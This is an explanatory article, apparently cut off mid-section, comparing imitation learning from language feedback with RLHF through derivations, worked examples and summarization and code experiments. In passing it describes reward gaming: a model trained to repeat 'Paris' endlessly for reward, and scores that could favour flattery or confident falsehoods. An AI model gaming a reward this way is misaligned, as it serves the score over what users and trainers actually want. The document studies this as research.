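# Imitation Learning from Language Feedback (ILF) as an alternative to RLHF

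## What ILF is and how it differs from RLHF

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) trains a language model using written criticism of its outputs. A person comments on an output in ordinary words, and a model rewrites the output to address the comments. Further training then makes the original model more likely to produce the rewritten version when given the same task. Its developers proposed ILF as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people usually judge which of two outputs is better without giving reasons.

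ILF began with a short workshop paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022), which described the core procedure without naming it and tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 100 comments the researchers had written themselves. The name came in March 2023, with two papers from a larger team that now included Tomasz Korbak. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) again worked on summaries, but used feedback from hired annotators on 5,000 of them. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2023) applied the method to short Python programs. Both papers also gave a mathematical justification for ILF, which the summarization paper presents as a form of Bayesian inference.

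The team made the safety case for the method in *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they also pointed out that Anthropic's Constitutional AI begins with a single round of ILF. In February 2024, Transactions on Machine Learning Research published *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, which merges the two papers and gives one general algorithm for both summaries and code.

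### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly on material from the internet. The resulting model continues a prompt plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer it well. RLHF is one way to improve its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe in detail.

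RLHF starts with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and finetuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 training prompts. This step is called supervised finetuning, which is further training that makes given target texts more probable.

Comparisons come next. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs of the model for the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs, so that a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, training minimizes

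−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the rejected one. The difference between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one output to the other.

In the last step the finetuned model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that its scores rise. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary pretraining, the quantity to maximize is

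r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the weight of the second term. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model trained only to maximize its score can produce outputs that score well but read badly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which had earlier used the same approach on Reddit summaries, explains that the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The ILF summarization studies adopted the same Reddit task.

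According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component of "post-training", alongside instruction finetuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct.

### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. It shows which output a person preferred, but not why. The forum post gives the example of an agent that ran to the right and reached a goal. If a person prefers that attempt to another, the agent may learn to reach goals or merely to run right. More comparisons can separate the two explanations, but only if they include attempts where the agent does one without the other.

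Comparisons also don't record how strongly an evaluator prefers one option to another. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An evaluator always values type A actions at 1. The evaluator values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. A wins most of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4 and A's is only 1.

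A written comment can convey both the reason and its weight, but it takes longer than a comparison. Annotators in the 2023 summarization study took about 62 seconds on average to compare two summaries and about 183 seconds to write feedback on one. Casper and colleagues regard this trade-off between rich and quick feedback as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. They add that it is hard to train a reward model on free-form comments, because people express themselves imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. ILF avoids this second problem by giving the comment directly to a language model, which can already interpret text, instead of converting it into a reward.

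### The algorithm

One round of ILF runs as follows.

1. The model receives a task c, such as a Reddit post to summarize, and writes a first output x₀.
2. A person reads the task and the output and writes a comment f.
3. A refinement model receives c, x₀ and f together and writes several refinements, that is, new versions of the output meant to incorporate the comment.
4. A scoring function rates each refinement, and the best one, x₁, goes forward.
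5. After steps 1 to 4 for many tasks, supervised finetuning trains the original model on the pairs (c, x₁), raising the probability it gives to x₁ when it sees c.

The training pair in step 5 consists of the task and the improved output, without the first output or the comment. The model learns to produce the improved output directly from the task, so nobody has to give it feedback once it is in use. This differs from earlier work on code in which people commented on a model's answer during use and the model repaired that one answer.

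The process can then repeat. The finetuned model writes first outputs for a new batch of tasks, and people comment on them, so the feedback addresses the model's current mistakes. The 2022 paper describes a single round. The 2023 summarization paper defines ILF as the repeated loop, although its main comparisons also use one round.

The refinement model can be any model that is good enough at following comments. For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues simply prompted FeedME, OpenAI's label for its GPT-3 models finetuned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model, CodeGen-Mono with 6.1 billion parameters, and finetuned a separate copy of it to repair code, using corrections that annotators had written. In the summarization study, unlike in the scheme above, the researchers finetuned a different model from the one whose summaries the annotators had criticized. FeedME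 wrote the first summaries, but OpenAI's interface did not allow outsiders to finetune it, so the researchers finetuned the plain GPT-3 model instead.

ILF looks most like the first step of RLHF, finetuning on demonstrations. Both are imitation learning, or training on examples of good behavior, but in ILF a model writes the examples, guided by human comments. For summaries, this saved annotators little time. They needed about 196 seconds to write an ideal summary, only 13 seconds more than to write a comment. Chen and colleagues expect a larger difference for programs, since repairing code can involve restructuring it, reading documentation and testing. Their timing data don't show whether this is true, because the average of 27 minutes per sample covers both the comment and the repair.

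Whether ILF counts as RLHF depends partly on the definition. Casper and colleagues reserve the term for methods that collect feedback, fit a reward model to it and optimize the language model against that reward, which excludes methods that train on language feedback without a reward model. ILF does keep a scoring function, labeled a reward model in the summarization paper's pseudocode, but uses it only to pick one refinement out of a handful. It doesn't then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the score further.

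### One program through every step

Chen and colleagues print an example that shows what a comment adds. The task is to write a Python function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The description includes one sample case: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer should be 37. The first output is this program:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
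    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function sorts the list and adds the first three entries. This works on the sample case, because 7, 10 and 20 add up to 37. But the task asks for positive numbers, and the function doesn't exclude the others. Given −5, 1, 2 and 3, it returns −2 instead of 6. Each task in the collection has three tests, but the description shows only one, so only a hidden test can catch this kind of mistake. A program that passes all its tests needs no feedback and is dropped at this stage.

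Annotators then saw up to ten failing programs for a task, chose one that looked easy to correct, and wrote a comment of one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it. They were told not to include whole lines of code, which would have turned the comment into the repair. In this case, the annotator wrote that the code adds the smallest three numbers instead of the smallest three positive ones, and that it needs to disregard negatives and zero.

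The refinement model receives the description, the faulty program and the comment. The refinement in the example keeps the program as it was and inserts one line before the sorting:

```python
lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

In the experiment, the refinement model wrote 30 candidate programs for each task. The researchers ran the tests on all of them, discarded those that failed, and picked one at random if several passed. The task description and the corrected program then form one training example for the original model. After training, that model receives only a task description.

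If a labeler had instead compared the faulty program with a worse one, such as one that added the three largest numbers, the labeler would have preferred the faulty program. A reward model would have learned to score it higher, and nothing in the data would have pointed to negative numbers or zero. The failed test also shows only that the program is wrong, not where the error is.

### Three ways to choose a refinement

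Refinements vary in quality, and the developers have used a different way of choosing among them in each study.

In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues sampled 20 refinements of each summary and used text embeddings to choose one. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers embedded the comment and every refinement, then kept the refinement whose vector had the smallest angle to the comment's (the highest cosine similarity). They assumed that a comment often describes what the better text would contain. If someone writes that the summary should mention the author's plan to move abroad, a refinement that mentions the plan will have a vector close to the comment's. The assumption fails for a comment such as "too long and hard to follow", which doesn't describe the content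 of a better summary. It held for the comments the researchers wrote themselves, but they later found that it failed for the more varied comments of hired annotators.

For the 2023 summaries the team replaced it with InstructRM, which is a question put to an instruction-following model. The model, again FeedME, sees the first summary, the comment and one refinement, and has to answer yes or no to whether the refinement incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

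R = p(Yes) / ( p(Yes) + p(No) )

These probabilities shift with the wording of the question, so the researchers wrote five versions of it, averaged the scores, and kept the highest-scoring of five refinements. InstructRM needs no training on human comparisons, and the comment doesn't have to resemble the improved text. But the comment does have to be good, because a refinement that incorporates bad advice should also score well.

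For programs, Chen and colleagues used a stricter check: unit tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A refinement scores 1 if it passes every test for its task and 0 otherwise. The scoring doesn't rely on a model's judgment, and misguided comments do less damage because aFrefinement that follows them into error will usually fail. However, passing doesn't prove that the comment had any influence, since, as Chen and colleagues note, the refinement model may have solved the task in some other way. The method is also limited to tasks for which someone can write such tests, which excludes summarization.

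## The argument that ILF is a form of Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference revises a probability distribution using evidence. Each possibility starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility holds. The products, rescaled to sum to 1, form the posterior. For a language model, the possibilities are all the texts it could write for a task. In the 2023 summarization paper, Scheurer and colleagues argue that ILF updates a model in this way, with written feedback as the evidence, and that RLHF does something similar. They derive the algorithm in the main text and again in an appendix.

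### From a target distribution to the best refinement

The first derivation starts from an ideal model. If R(x₁ | c) is the quality of output x₁ for task c, the ideal model produces each output with probability

p\*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp( β R(x₁ | c) )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all possible texts. Better outputs get more probability, and a larger β widens the difference. Training should bring the model π close to this target by minimizing, on average over tasks,

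KL(p\*, π) = Σ p\*(x₁ | c) log p\*(x₁ | c) − Σ p\*(x₁ | c) log π(x₁ | c)

The first sum doesn't depend on the model, so training can only affect the second. With its minus sign, the second sum is the cross-entropy, which supervised finetuning minimizes. Finetuning on texts drawn from p\* would therefore solve the problem.

Unfortunately, nobody can draw texts from p\*, because that would require scoring every possible text. Scheurer and colleagues use importance sampling instead, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Their samples come from ILF's refinement process. If ρ stands for the refinement model, the probability that this process ends in a given x₁ is

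q(x₁ | c) = Σ π(x₀ | c) p(f | c, x₀) ρ(x₁ | c, x₀, f)

where the sum runs over all first outputs x₀ and comments f. Because q produces some texts more often than p\* would, each sampled refinement needs a corrective weight, p\*(x₁ | c) / q(x₁ | c).

Two simplifications make the weights computable. Scheurer and colleagues assume that q is the same for every sampled refinement, which they justify by the high quality of human feedback. They also replace the quality R(x₁ | c) with the InstructRM score. The weight of refinement i, as a share of the total, is then

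wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

For three refinements with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are:

| Score | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.002 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If one refinement scores 0.3 higher than another, its weight is 1.35 times as large at β = 1 and 20 times as large at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the best refinement's weight approaches 1 and the loss becomes −log π(x₁ | c) for that refinement alone, which is the loss used in ILF's finetuning step. The 2023 paper omits the minus sign from its final formula, and Chen and colleagues restore it in the journal version.

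### The derivation by expectation-maximization

The appendix starts from a yes-or-no variable I, which equals 1 if an output is good by human standards. The aim is to raise the probability that the model's output is good:

log p(I=1 | c) = log Σ π(x₁ | c) p(I=1 | c, x₁)

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximize. But for any distribution q over outputs, the following quantity never exceeds it:

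F(π, q) = Σ q(x₁ | c) log[ π(x₁ | c) p(I=1 | c, x₁) / q(x₁ | c) ]

This is the evidence lower bound, so named because I=1 serves as the evidence. Expectation-maximization raises it by alternating between an E-step, which improves q while keeping the model fixed, and an M-step, which improves the model while keeping q fixed. With q fixed, F depends on the model only through log π(x₁ | c), so the M-step is just supervised finetuning on samples from q.

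In ILF, collecting comments and refinements is the E-step, and finetuning is the M-step. Scheurer and colleagues set the probability that a refinement is good proportional to exp(R/β), so q is the distribution of refinements reweighted by that factor. Picking the highest-scoring refinement approximates sampling from q.

β has opposite meanings in the two derivations. The main text multiplies the reward by β and the appendix divides the reward by it, so β = 10 in the main text corresponds to β = 0.1 in the appendix. Only the best refinement remains in the limit as β goes to infinity in the main text, or to zero in the appendix. RLHF formulas follow the appendix's convention.

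### The corresponding result for RLHF

The comparison with RLHF is based on earlier work by two members of the ILF team. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, asked why RLHF needs its KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, illustrates this with a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". The model learned to repeat the word as often as possible, although one mention would have earned the same reward.

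With the penalty, the best possible model is

π\*(x | c) = π₀(x | c) exp( r(x, c)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Substituting π\* into the RLHF objective gives

E[r] − β KL(π, π₀) = −β KL(π, π\*) + β log Z

where E[r] is the model's average reward. The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from π to the posterior π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in "control as inference", a line of research that treats decision-making as probabilistic inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses it to interpret an RLHF model as a pretrained predictor updated on evidence, an idea that matters for the safety argument.

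The shared framing shows that both methods can be understood as moving a model toward a distribution that favors high-scoring outputs. As Korbak and colleagues point out, it also separates two kinds of failure, since the target distribution may misrepresent what people want or training may fail to reach it. However, it doesn't show that ILF and RLHF perform equally well or are equally safe. The equations hold for any score, including one that rewards flattery or confident falsehoods, and the two methods use different scores and sampling processes. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that even for RLHF, the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing training settings.

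### What each direction of KL divergence favors

ILF minimizes the forward divergence, KL(p\*, π), whereas RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π, π\*). The forward divergence averages over outputs drawn from the target distribution, so it is large when the model rarely produces outputs that are common under the target. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs. It is large when the model often produces outputs that are rare under the target, but it increases little when the model misses one of several good outputs.

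Suppose the target distribution gives two good answers a probability of 0.495 each and a bad answer 0.01. The first of the two available models gives one good answer 0.98 and the remaining two answers 0.01 each. The second gives all three answers one third each.

| Model | Forward KL(target, model) | Reverse KL(model, target) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always gives one good answer | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Gives all three equally often | 0.36 | 0.91 |

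The forward divergence favors the even model, which still gives the bad answer a third of the time. The reverse divergence favors the narrow model, which almost never gives the second good answer.

This contrast holds only if neither model can match the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a sufficiently flexible model can approach the same target by minimizing either divergence. The shape of the target then matters more than the direction of the divergence, and RLHF's target can itself be very narrow. If two outputs are equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely under the target.

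The direction of the divergence also affects how much a model forgets. Lambert explains why finetuning does not cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though its forward divergence favors broad coverage. To cover a new target, finetuning can take probability away from old behavior, while reinforcement learning can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest in place.

In practice, the forward direction requires samples from a source other than the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) classifies ILF as "off-policy" self-distillation because the model learns from texts written with the help of feedback rather than from its own unaided attempts.

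### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

The first gap is that the score measures whether a refinement incorporates the comment, rather than how good the summary is. Scheurer and colleagues argue that a summary's quality doesn't depend on the earlier draft or the comment, but that a scorer can assess it more easily by looking at them. They asked annotators to address only the most important shortcoming of each summary, so a refinement could fix that shortcoming, introduce a factual error, and still score well. For programs, unit tests avoid this problem by checking the program's behavior directly.

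The assumption that q is constant is also hard to defend. Even if all refinements are equally good, they needn't be equally likely. Take two 40-token summaries whose tokens have typical probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. The first summary is about 68 times as likely as the second, because the per-token differences multiply. If the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.6, the simplified formula at β = 10 gives the first 20 times the second's weight. The correct formula would give the first less than a third of the second's weight. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues soften the assumption to "relatively constant", and the abstract describes ILF as minimizing KL divergence and no longer as Bayesian inference.

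Oddly, the assumption makes the target more sensible. The main text's p\* contains no prior, so only a higher score can favor fluent text. InstructRM scores lie between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 the best text is therefore at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. Because meaningless strings vastly outnumber good summaries, they would receive almost all the probability. But the algorithm samples from q and then leaves q out of the weights. With many samples, this amounts to training toward a distribution proportional to q(x₁ | c) exp(βR), which the appendix also uses. This distribution resembles the RLHF posterior, with the refinement process replacing the original model as the prior.

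In ILF, the comment only guides the refinement model. ILF doesn't estimate how likely the comment is, so it doesn't enter this formula as evidence in the usual Bayesian sense. By contrast, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a posterior by multiplying the original model's probability for an answer by the probability that the answer would receive a given comment. If that comment is praise, answers that would tend to attract praise become more likely.

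#### The large-β limit and diversity

Scheurer and colleagues say that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, yields a varied distribution of good outputs, from which users can choose. Yet as β grows without limit, p\* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, the same collapse that Korbak and colleagues criticize in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

The summarization study avoids a full collapse because it generated only five refinements per summary. If scores never tie, the best of five falls within the top fifth of the refinement model's possible outputs about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so about a third of the training examples come from below it. Generating more refinements would leave less variety. All passing programs get the same score, however, so even an infinite β leaves every correct program in the target, in proportion to how often the refinement process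 produces it.

Whether such a collapse is harmful depends on what the model is used for. A commenter on the forum post argued that a model should often converge on the single output that looks best, and that anyone who wants variety should include it in the reward. Korbak replied that such convergence suits a system meant to make decisions, but perhaps not one meant to represent human knowledge.

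#### The inexact E-step

Expectation-maximization normally guarantees that a round of training won't lower the probability of a good output. The guarantee requires an exact E-step, in which q equals the model's distribution reweighted by each output's chance of being good. The bound F then equals log p(I=1 | c) at the start of the M-step, so raising F raises that log probability at least as much.

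ILF samples from the refinement process instead of the exact posterior. The two distributions would generally match only if the refinements, before selection, were distributed like the model's first outputs, which would mean the feedback was useless. Without the exact E-step, a round of ILF can make the model worse. Suppose a model produces output A 80% of the time and output B 20% of the time, and that A has a 90% chance of being good and B a 10% chance. The model's overall chance of a good output is 74%. An exact E-step followed by perfect finetuning would raise this to about 88%. If misguided comments led to refinements that were A only 60% of the time, perfect finetuning on them would lower it to 58%.

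The inexact step also allows feedback to add something new. Chen and colleagues trained on programming tasks for which the original model had generated no correct program. Reweighting those attempts would have left nothing to learn from, but comments on them could lead to correct programs.

In place of the guarantee, experiments therefore have to check that the selected refinements are better on average than the model's current outputs. If they are, the forward direction helps. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that moving toward a better teacher under forward cross-entropy improves the average reward, given standard assumptions about small updates. Under the reverse divergence, the average reward may not improve. Their counterexample has an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The better teacher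 chooses the mediocre action much less often than the model does, and the update that makes the model choose it less often can also make the bad action more likely.

Another approach is to improve the E-step. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, treat a model given the feedback as only an approximation to the posterior. They train this model to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones before the original model learns from it. ILF has no such step within a round.

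Recent tests suggest that the approximation can be poor. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a feedback-informed teacher matched the RLHF-style posterior exactly, finetuning on its outputs would initially push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The proof covers a single prompt with pass-or-fail rewards. They also measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the updates of two self-distillation methods aligned with the direction that raises reward on unseen problems. For coding with the Qwen3-8B model, self-distillation scored −0.17 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.12. In mathematics, all 24 self-distillation variants on Qwen3 models scored below zero, although those on an Olmo model were slightly positive. These methods train on the model's own attempts token by token, whereas ILF selects whole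 refinements, so the results don't measure ILF directly. They do show that giving a model helpful information isn't enough to make it match the posterior that the theory requires.

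## What the experiments on summaries and code found

The theory doesn't guarantee that a round of ILF improves a model, so the case for the method depends on experiments. The ILF team ran its experiments in 2022 and 2023 on GPT-3 and a smaller code model, both far weaker than current systems, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons are still informative because they show how ILF performed against other ways of training the same models and how much the written comments contributed.

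### Whether models could act on a comment

In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether a model could make a requested correction. They generated sentences with up to ten insults, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", and asked models to remove one to three of the insults. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time. In the 2023 version of the test, Scheurer and colleagues report 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the next size down, and under 2% for the two smallest. Training to follow instructions didn't help, as the largest FeedME model scored 35.8%. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because the target in the example above also drops the commas, and a model that removed the right word but kept them got no credit. Even so, the gap between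 model sizes is large, and the team used only the largest models for summaries.

### The 2022 study

The researchers then wrote comments on summaries of 100 Reddit posts, finetuned the largest GPT-3 on the selected refinements, and tested it on 100 new posts. They measured win rates against the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer a method's output, with ties counted as half, so 50% means evaluators prefer the two equally often.

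Scheurer and colleagues report a win rate of 51.0 ± 5.0% (standard error) for ILF. FeedME, which had written the first summaries, scored 35.0%, and GPT-3 without finetuning scored 19.0%. GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's uncorrected summaries reached 44.0%, so more than half of ILF's lead over FeedME appeared without any feedback. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred ILF to that model 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, which is only 1.4 standard errors above 50%.

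### The larger summarization study

For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators, who worked on 5,000 training posts. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. About 77% of the comments were about missing information, and 16% were about factual accuracy. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

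The annotators' own summaries replaced the Reddit users' as the standard of comparison and were much harder to beat, since evaluators preferred them to the Reddit summaries 72% of the time. The table gives win rates against the annotators' summaries on 698 test posts, for models trained with 5,000 examples. In the two "best of 64" rows, a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries.

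| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5 ± 1.6% | not included |
| GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7% | not included |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| ILF | 31.3 ± 1.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
| FeedME, best of 64 | above ILF | 45.1 ± 1.9% |
| ILF, best of 64 | not included | 50.8 ± 1.9% |

ILF clearly improved on FeedME, but its lead over finetuning on human summaries is much less certain. That lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as independent, and 0.6 points in the second. In the first evaluation, the lead appeared at all three training sizes (100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples), which is some evidence that it is real.

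The two evaluations also show how noisy the ratings were. Both used the same summaries from ILF and from the model trained on human summaries, yet ILF's score rose by 4.7 points and the other model's by 6.5, and each change is larger than ILF's lead. Scheurer and colleagues attribute the changes to differences in the other summaries being ranked and to disagreement among annotators.

Even a tie would be surprising, because the human summaries were better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the refinements more easily, since it gave them a higher probability than the human summaries before finetuning (an average loss of 1.37 compared with 1.61). If they are right, a model can learn more from a slightly worse example when that example is closer to what the model would write. The experiments fit this explanation but don't separate it from the effects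 of differences in content or style.

#### Why the 2022 result did not recur

With 100 training examples, ILF scored 19.6 ± 1.5% in the 2023 study. Finetuning on uncorrected summaries gave the same score, and FeedME did better than both. In 2022, also with 100 examples, ILF ranked first and FeedME third.

The stronger human summaries explain much of the fall from 51.0% to 19.6%, but not why ILF lost its lead over the other methods, since all of them were compared with the same summaries. Scheurer and colleagues list several other changes. In 2022, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, under instructions to say how a summary could be improved, whereas the hired annotators wrote more varied comments. The researchers also judged the final summaries in 2022, while independent evaluators did so in 2023. The selection method, prompts and training settings differed too.

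Scheurer and colleagues think the different comments may have mattered a lot, but they didn't vary one factor at a time. ILF's 2022 lead over finetuning on uncorrected summaries may also have been partly chance. The 2023 result deserves more weight because it comes from independent judges and about seven times as many test posts.

### How much the comments contributed

Before any finetuning, Scheurer and colleagues had evaluators compare several kinds of rewritten summary with FeedME's first summaries to separate the causes of improvement. Evaluators also checked whether each rewrite fixed the most important problem the comment raised. The standard errors are about two points.

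| Summary | Win rate against first summary | Fixes the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without seeing the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewritten using the comment, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewritten using the comment, chosen by InstructRM | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by an annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Asking FeedME for a better summary raised the win rate to 9.4 points above 50%. Including the human comment added 4.5 points, and selecting among refinements with InstructRM added another 5.2. InstructRM uses the comment to score refinements, so some of the gain from selection also depends on human feedback. Selecting among refinements made without a comment might also have helped, but the researchers didn't test that. In the 2022 study, refining without a comment had almost no effect, with a win rate of 50.3%, so its benefit seems to depend on the prompt or the data.

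The comments clearly affected what the model corrected. Their effect on the finetuned model is harder to judge, because Scheurer and colleagues never finetuned GPT-3 on rewrites made without comments. They compared ILF with finetuning on FeedME's first summaries, and ILF's 4.0-point lead in that comparison combines the effects of rewriting, comments and selection.

Length may also have contributed to ILF's gain. On a separate set of 200 posts, picking the longest of five refinements beat a random choice 65.0 ± 2.7% of the time, compared with 56.0 ± 3.0% for InstructRM. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons reached 63.3%, no better than the length rule, and the embedding method from 2022 scored 48.3%, about chance. Missing information was the most common complaint, so evaluators may have liked longer summaries because they covered more of the post. The annotators' summaries averaged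 41 tokens and FeedME's first summaries 29. Scheurer and colleagues don't give an average length for the refinements, so it is unclear from their figures how much of ILF's gain came from length alone.

This result weakens the case for InstructRM more than the case for comments. One of InstructRM's five question wordings did no better than chance, and a rule that ignored both the comment and the content did better than all five combined.

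### Comparison with reward models

None of these studies trained a model with RLHF. For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling instead, in which FeedME generated 64 summaries of each test post and the reward model picked one. They cite earlier work in which best-of-N sampling was often competitive with reinforcement learning. This still isn't a direct comparison of ILF with RLHF, because best-of-64 repeats the search for every answer instead of changing the model, as reinforcement learning does.

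FeedME with best-of-64 beat ILF by 9.1 points in the second evaluation, a difference well outside the error bars. But it generated 64 times as many summaries at test time, so these results don't establish whether a model learns more from comments or from comparisons.

Combining ILF with a reward model gave the highest score. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the ILF model, the win rate against human summaries was 50.8%, which Scheurer and colleagues call human-level performance. This was 5.7 points above best-of-64 with FeedME, or about two standard errors of the difference. The researchers conclude that comments and comparisons contribute separate information. That is plausible, but finetuning GPT-3 on uncorrected summaries had already produced a model 4.8 points better than FeedME. Without a best-of-64 result for that model, it is unclear how much of the combined method's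 advantage came from comments.

The experiment also gave each method the same number of annotations, although writing a comment took about three times as long as comparing two summaries. At the annotators' average speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours, 5,000 comments about 253 hours, and 5,000 summaries about 272 hours. Annotators could have made almost 15,000 comparisons in the time needed for the comments. More comparisons might well have improved the reward model, whose accuracy rose from 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons to 73.4% with 5,000.

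The timings may understate how long it takes to write a comment or a summary from scratch, because the same annotator did all three tasks for a post and could use what they had already read and thought about.

### Repeated rounds and changes to the model

Scheurer and colleagues also tested ILF over repeated rounds, using batches of 100 refinements. They finetuned GPT-3 on one batch, then trained it further on refinements of summaries written by the finetuned model. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries 53.2 ± 1.9% of the time over those of a model whose second batch of refinements also came from the first round.

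The advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline, for which the researchers trained GPT-3 in one go on an equal number of first-round refinements. Two rounds of ILF had a win rate of 49.4% against this model, and three rounds had 50.9%. The researchers also combined the refinements from all rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from the beginning. This scored 48.9% with two rounds of data but 55.6% with three.

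Scheurer and colleagues suspect that a model trained on one batch after another forgets what it learned from earlier ones, which would explain why training on the combined data worked better after three rounds. They can't explain why it didn't help after two. The training settings also differed between some of the models. The results give some reason to collect feedback on newer outputs, but they don't show that repeating the procedure works better than a single larger round.

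Another variant trained the model to write both a critique of a first summary and a refinement of it. Its win rate against human summaries was 26.1%, about ten points below ordinary ILF in the same evaluation. Scheurer and colleagues think the combined task may have been too difficult for the model or may have needed more data.

The researchers also measured how far finetuning moved GPT-3 from its original distribution, because earlier research on comparison feedback had linked larger shifts to unwanted behavior. ILF produced the largest KL divergence in both directions. The paper's text ranks finetuning on human summaries second and finetuning on initial summaries last, but its results table reverses that order. For the direction that RLHF penalizes, the table lists 1.10 for ILF, 0.83 for initial summaries and 0.55 for human summaries.

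Even the agreed result is narrow, because the researchers measured text that the models generated without a Reddit post. The table's larger divergence for best-of-64, 3.17, isn't comparable with the ILF figure, because it comes from a formula for how far choosing one sample out of 64 shifts the output from FeedME's distribution. It therefore can't show that ILF changes a model less.

### The code study

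Chen and colleagues tested ILF on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginner programming tasks. Their model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, attempted each task 30 times and never solved 321 of them. Annotators commented on failed programs and repaired them. The researchers kept only comments that were accurate and repairs that passed the tests without changing too much of the program.

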